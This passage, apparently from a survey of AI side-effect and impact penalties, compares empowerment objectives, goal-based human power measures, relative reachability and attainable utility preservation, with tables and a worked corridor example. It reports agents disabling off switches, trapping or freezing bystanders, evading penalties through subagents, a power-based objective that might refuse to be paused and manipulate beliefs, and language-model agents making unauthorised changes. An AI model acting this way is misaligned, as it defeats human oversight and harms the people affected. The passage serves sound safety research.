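| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

A preference as strong as 14 to 4 would arise by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be chance. The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less. It did not measure how much control they had over their programs, and nobody compared Empower with an equally brief trained assistant.

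Ellis and colleagues made that comparison on 554 competition problems, with a language model in place of the programmer. With Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer, the pair solved 28.2 per cent of the problems when the assistant was trained with Empower, and 9.7 per cent when it was trained to write the programmer's next 20 tokens. This roughly matches the 192 per cent improvement that the paper's abstract reports. With the untrained assistant, the pair solved 17.0 per cent, so Empower's improvement over no training was about 66 per cent. With Gemma 3 27B as the programmer, the success rate was 17.6 per cent with Empower and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative.

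Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent. They think their own method avoids this risk because it concerns the person's empowerment rather than the assistant's.

### When helping one person disempowers another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only its user. The experiment used 400 random layouts of walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which reappeared elsewhere when reached. The assistant could move boxes and learned by trial and error.

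Some assistants received a reward for the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. Others tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 per row.

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Helping with inferred goal |
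|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. Others arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when pursuing the user's inferred goal, probably because the bystander got in the way.

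The 27 per cent figure may be low partly because the program used a simplified estimate of the user's empowerment. It assumed that the bystander would move at random, so freezing the bystander brought the assistant little benefit. A more accurate estimate would have accounted for a frozen bystander being easier to predict. Since noise lowers empowerment, the assistant might then have had a reason to freeze the bystander.

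The results also depend on the baseline. In one layout the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have let the bystander out. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

Yang and colleagues then rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and nobody knows how to weight the two people's empowerment fairly. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take.

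### Influence that serves no goal

Even with no bystanders, raising a person's empowerment can leave them worse off. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to act. The assistant can make the four goals reachable, or it can make a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to those goals respond to the person, but it can't do both.

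With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. If the assistant makes the goals reachable instead, the person can achieve any one of four goals at any of three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the useless board. Counting only final states, as in the original definition, leads to the same choice, because the board gives 6 bits and the goals give 2.32.

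Rearranging a keyboard at random also leaves the capacity from keys to letters unchanged. A person who did not know the new layout would type nonsense, but their empowerment would be as high as before.

### Counting goals that a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this problem by measuring power in terms of goals. For each goal g that a person might have, C_g is the probability that they would reach it if they tried, reduced to allow for any delay. The person's power is

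I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1 and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Raising C_g to this power favours reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person is certain to reach count for as much as eight that they would reach half the time. The board of switches adds nothing to this sum, while making all four goals reachable gives 2 bits.

The assistant does not have to know which goal a person has, but it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant could exploit the choice of list. They also compared empowerment with goal-based power in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, so no useless switches could distort the result. The two measures still put a pair of states in the same order only about 79 per cent of the time.

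Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 4 bits each, P is 3. If one of them falls to 2 bits, P cannot exceed 2, however powerful the other becomes. An assistant that maximised P would therefore have much less reason to trap a bystander than one that added up everyone's empowerment.

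Heitzig and Potham argue from an analysis of simple situations that their objective would encourage an AI system to follow instructions, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of objective, finds however that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed. The paper leaves open whether refusing would be bad, since the system would refuse only when this increased human power overall. But the system would use its own model of the world to decide that, and people are most likely to want to pause a system when they suspect its model is wrong. The paper warns that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model.

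## Entropy penalties and option-based measures compared

An impact penalty can also be based on options, so that the agent loses reward when an action changes what it could do later, regardless of how much heat the action gives off. The two best-known penalties of this kind are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP).

### Impact as a change in ability

The main argument for measuring options comes from Alex Turner, who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout. Turner thinks physical changes matter to people only because they affect how well people can achieve their goals. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to start by comparing physical states, as earlier proposals did, for example by how far particles had moved or how many variables had changed. Painting a few cars pink has little impact because everyone can still do nearly everything they could before, while filling the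 universe with pink cars would have an enormous impact because it would leave no room for anything else.

The argument also applies to entropy penalties, because entropy production measures a physical change. An entropy penalty therefore penalises boiling a kettle more than erasing the key to an irreplaceable archive.

People's abilities are hard to model, so Turner uses the agent's abilities as a stand-in. This often works. For example, a robot that smashes a factory's machines can no longer make anything with them, and neither can the owners. But a robot and a person in the same building may have quite different options, so this substitution is the weakest step in the argument.

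### Relative reachability

Victoria Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Earlier methods had penalised an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. Under such a penalty, breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred, because neither can be undone. If an agent's task requires an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid other irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

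Relative reachability depends on how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states s. R(x; s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to get from x to s. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching s from x.

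In one test, a box stood between an agent and its goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. Neither push allowed an exact return to the starting state, so the older penalty was the same for both and the agent took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalised pushing the box into the corner more heavily, and the agent took the longer route.

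In other tests, the agent's behaviour depended on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back so that it would break as it would have without the agent. The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, prevented both behaviours.

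### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most it could collect of auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. With Ø as the null action, the penalty is

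Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, Ø)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, Ø).

Dividing by the second sum removes the units, and an agent that gives up every auxiliary reward has a penalty of exactly 1. Designers therefore do not have to decide how much task reward a joule per kelvin is worth, though they still have to choose a weight for the penalty.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, because staying on makes every auxiliary reward easier to obtain.

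Turner and his co-authors tested the penalty in five small grid worlds. A pass means that the agent behaved in the best available way.

| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not wedge a crate in a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Do not bump into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Do not disable the off switch | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rescue a vase and leave it safe | Pass | Fail | Pass |
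| Do not stop a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

AUP normally used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards, though five were enough in the crate test. The table is only weak evidence that goals are a better basis for a penalty than states, because the version of relative reachability in the comparison penalised only losses and used a baseline in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices.

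AUP also has to compare outcomes far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that the agent stays on, discounted by γ = 0.996 per step. Disabling the off switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The difference is only 1, so the agent disabled the switch under a version of AUP that compared single steps. The successful version simulated several steps of inaction after each choice, which was long enough for the agent that had done nothing to be switched off.

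### Larger worlds and a different baseline

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, but that reward included no penalty for disturbing the green cells. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration.

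AUP caused 28 per cent as many side effects as the same learning algorithm without a penalty in the easiest building task, and 63 per cent as many in a more crowded one. In a task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39 per cent as many and earned 11 per cent more reward. In the removal task, it prevented only about a quarter of the side effects.

Agents given a cruder penalty, based on how many cells differed from their starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the removal task and the crowded building task. They also earned less reward, and usually none where cells appeared at random. The side-effect result counts somewhat against Turner's argument, but the scoring favoured the cruder penalty because the side-effect score also compared physical states. It measured how far the green cells had moved from where they would otherwise have been.

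Krakovna's group meanwhile changed its mind about the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the vase stays intact in that world and the agent has a reason to close the door.

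They therefore compared the agent with one that had done nothing from the outset, and rewarded it for staying able to complete possible future tasks. When actions have no random effects, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They proved that in such worlds it never gives the agent a reason to interfere with events unrelated to its task. In tests small enough to calculate the reward exactly, the agent avoided all side effects. In the largest test, where a neural network approximated the reward, side effects fell from three per episode to about one.

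Recent research on language-model agents has mostly taken other approaches. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from weaker overseers, and raises the penalty's weight after each observed failure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges side effects by what the user had authorised. Across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. AUP might barely penalise many of these changes, such as calendar edits, because an agent can easily reverse them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents notice that reading a record can remove one of their own later options.

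### A locked door and a heater

A small example shows how the measures differ. A person stands in the middle cell of a five-cell corridor. At each step they can stay put or move one cell left or right, so they can reach all five cells in two steps. A robot in a separate room has one chance to act. It can do nothing, lock the door to the person's right, or run a heater from the mains. Locking the door takes 10 J and leaves the person three cells they can reach. The heater turns 1 kJ of electricity into heat, which nobody notices.

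The scores depend on several further assumptions:

- **Entropy:** all the energy becomes heat at 293 K.
- **The robot's path entropy and empowerment:** the robot is far from the walls of its room and has the same five moves as the agent on the grid used earlier. Only its own position counts, over two steps.
- **The person's empowerment:** the person's moves never fail, and the person can sense which cell they are in.
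- **Relative reachability:** the state of the world is the person's cell. The robot predicts that the person will wander at random for as long as it takes to visit every cell they can get to, and delay does not matter.
- **AUP:** there are five auxiliary rewards, one for each cell. The robot can collect each reward once, at any time when the person is in the matching cell.

The person eventually visits all five cells without the lock but only three with it, so two fifths of the states and of the auxiliary rewards are lost.

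| Measure | Lock the door | Run the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy produced (J/K) | 0.03 | 3.4 |
| Robot's path entropy (nats) | 3.22, unchanged | 3.22, unchanged |
| Robot's empowerment (bits) | 3.70, unchanged | 3.70, unchanged |
| Person's empowerment (bits) | falls from 2.32 to 1.58 | 2.32, unchanged |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.4 | 0 |
| AUP penalty | 0.4 | 0 |

The entropy penalty for the heater is 100 times the penalty for the lock, although only the lock restricts anyone. A robot that maximised its own path entropy or empowerment would be indifferent between the two. The lock reduces the person's empowerment by 0.74 bits, and both option-based penalties are lower for the heater.

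### Whose options count

Relative reachability and AUP give the right answer here only because the robot expects the person to wander. Suppose it predicts instead that the person will sit at a desk in the middle cell all day. The person then visits one cell whether or not the door is locked, so both penalties for locking it fall to zero. Locking the door still lowers the person's empowerment by 0.74 bits, because empowerment depends on where they could go.

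Both penalties are again zero if the robot has a key, because it can unlock the door whenever it likes, so every cell remains reachable and every auxiliary reward remains available. But the person is confined for as long as the robot leaves the door locked. Yang and colleagues point out that, under both penalties, a state can stay reachable even though the bystander's own actions no longer influence it.

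Heitzig and Potham likewise object that the two penalties measure abilities from the agent's perspective. Their alternative counts the goals a person can reach. If the person has five possible goals, each to stand in a different one of the five cells, and delay does not matter, this measure gives the same loss of 0.74 bits.

Defenders of AUP can reply that it needs only a model of the agent's own prospects, while measuring people's options requires knowing who is nearby, what they can do and what they can sense. This simplification is useful in a factory, where the robot and its owners depend on the same machines, but in the corridor it leaves out the person whose options are at stake.

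The measures also differ in what the robot must predict and in how they treat power:

| Measure | Whose options count | What the robot must predict | Gaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | Nobody's | Heat given off, or its own meter reading | Not penalised as such |
| Reward for the robot's path entropy or empowerment | The robot's | Its own possible futures | Rewarded |
| Relative reachability | The robot's | Which states it could reach after acting and after doing nothing | Not penalised |
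| AUP | The robot's | The best it could do for each auxiliary reward | Penalised |
| Reward for the person's empowerment | The person's | What the person could do and sense | Rewarded if it gives the person more options |

Relative reachability is the hardest to calculate, since it compares every state with every other. A game with a billion states has 10¹⁸ such pairs. AUP needs one learned estimate for each auxiliary reward.

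### Dependence on the chosen variables

Option-based penalties depend on how the designers define a state, even though they are meant to avoid the choice of a physical description. Suppose the building keeps a log of whether the heater has ever run, and the designers add this to the robot's model. The model now has ten states, five cells with the heater unused and the same five with it used. Running the heater makes all five "unused" states unreachable, a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Locking the door makes only two of the ten unreachable, a penalty of 0.2, so adding the log to the model has reversed the ranking of the two actions.

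AUP depends on its auxiliary rewards in the same way. Suppose each reward function gives every cell a random value between 0 and 1, and the robot can choose one cell and collect its value. The best of five cells is worth 5/6 on average, and the best of three is worth 3/4. The penalty for locking the door is then (5/6 − 3/4)/(5/6) = 0.1, a quarter of its earlier value.

Turner and his co-authors suggest choosing auxiliary rewards from tasks that people care about. A robot that has already learned to handle vases, clean floors and operate equipment would be penalised for anything that interfered with those tasks. This is much less work than listing every possible accident, but designers must still specify what matters. The entropy penalty depends less on designers' choices, since any sensible grouping of the room's states gives about the same figure for the heater.

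### Gaining power and handing it over

Penalising gains makes AUP better than relative reachability at discouraging an agent from accumulating power, but it also discourages helpful changes. Suppose the corridor door starts locked and the robot has one chance to open it. Opening it raises the number of available auxiliary rewards from three to all five, so the penalty for freeing the person is 2/3, compared with 2/5 for trapping them. If the robot's task is to open the door, the task reward can outweigh this penalty, but a robot with another task would have a reason to leave the door shut. Relative reachability does not penalise opening it.

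A more serious objection is that an agent could evade AUP by building subagents, separate machines that act on its behalf. Stuart Armstrong developed this objection, and *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) summarises his conclusions. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent builds a powerful machine that it cannot command, its own abilities may hardly change, but the machine can still do what the penalty was meant to prevent. An agent cannot use subagents in this way to evade penalties that apply only to losses.

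A penalty on losses alone leaves the agent free to gain power directly and to disable its off switch. Adding a penalty on gains prevents this but gives the agent a reason to build a subagent and hand power to it. The agent must do so without changing its own abilities much, which limits the kind of subagent it can build, but Naiff and Goel report that these limits are loose. An entropy penalty that counted only the agent's own metered electricity would have the same gap, since the subagent could use another supply.

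### Chaos

Naiff and Goel use an example of Armstrong's to show how long-term effects can dominate a measure of physical change. In the example, an AI system works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

Relative reachability has a similar problem if its states are too detailed. Suppose an agent could bring about any of 1,000 exact weather patterns, and a small disturbance replaces them with 1,000 different ones. The agent can no longer reach any of the original patterns, so the disturbance receives the full penalty for losing them. Grouping similar patterns would prevent this, but someone has to choose the groups.

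AUP with random auxiliary rewards does much better here. The best of 1,000 random values is about 0.999 whichever set of patterns the agent has, and the typical difference between the two sets is only 0.001. But if the agent lost half of the original patterns and gained none, the best remaining value would also fall by only about 0.001. With so many options left, AUP would penalise the loss of half of them about as lightly as a harmless reshuffling. Turner and his co-authors offer a partial answer from SafeLife, where one auxiliary reward was often enough. They suspect that destructive actions make a wide range of goals harder at once. That is plausible for smashing a machine that many goals depend on, but less so for destroying an archive that only historians use.

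### Doing nothing and running out of energy

Both option-based penalties depend on a null action, which is difficult to define. A driverless car might crash if it did nothing, so its baseline could be to follow the road instead, but then each task would need its own definition of doing nothing. A penalty on metered energy avoids this problem.

Using energy can also remove options. The heater in the corridor ran from the mains, so using 1 kJ left everyone able to do what they could do before. Suppose it had instead drawn the last 1 kJ from a battery that also powers an emergency door, which is the only way out and takes 500 J to open. Running the heater would then leave people unable to get out. Relative reachability would penalise this if the robot's model included the state of the door, and AUP would penalise it if one of the auxiliary rewards were for opening the door. The entropy penalty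 would be 3.4 J/K whether the heater ran from the mains or the battery.
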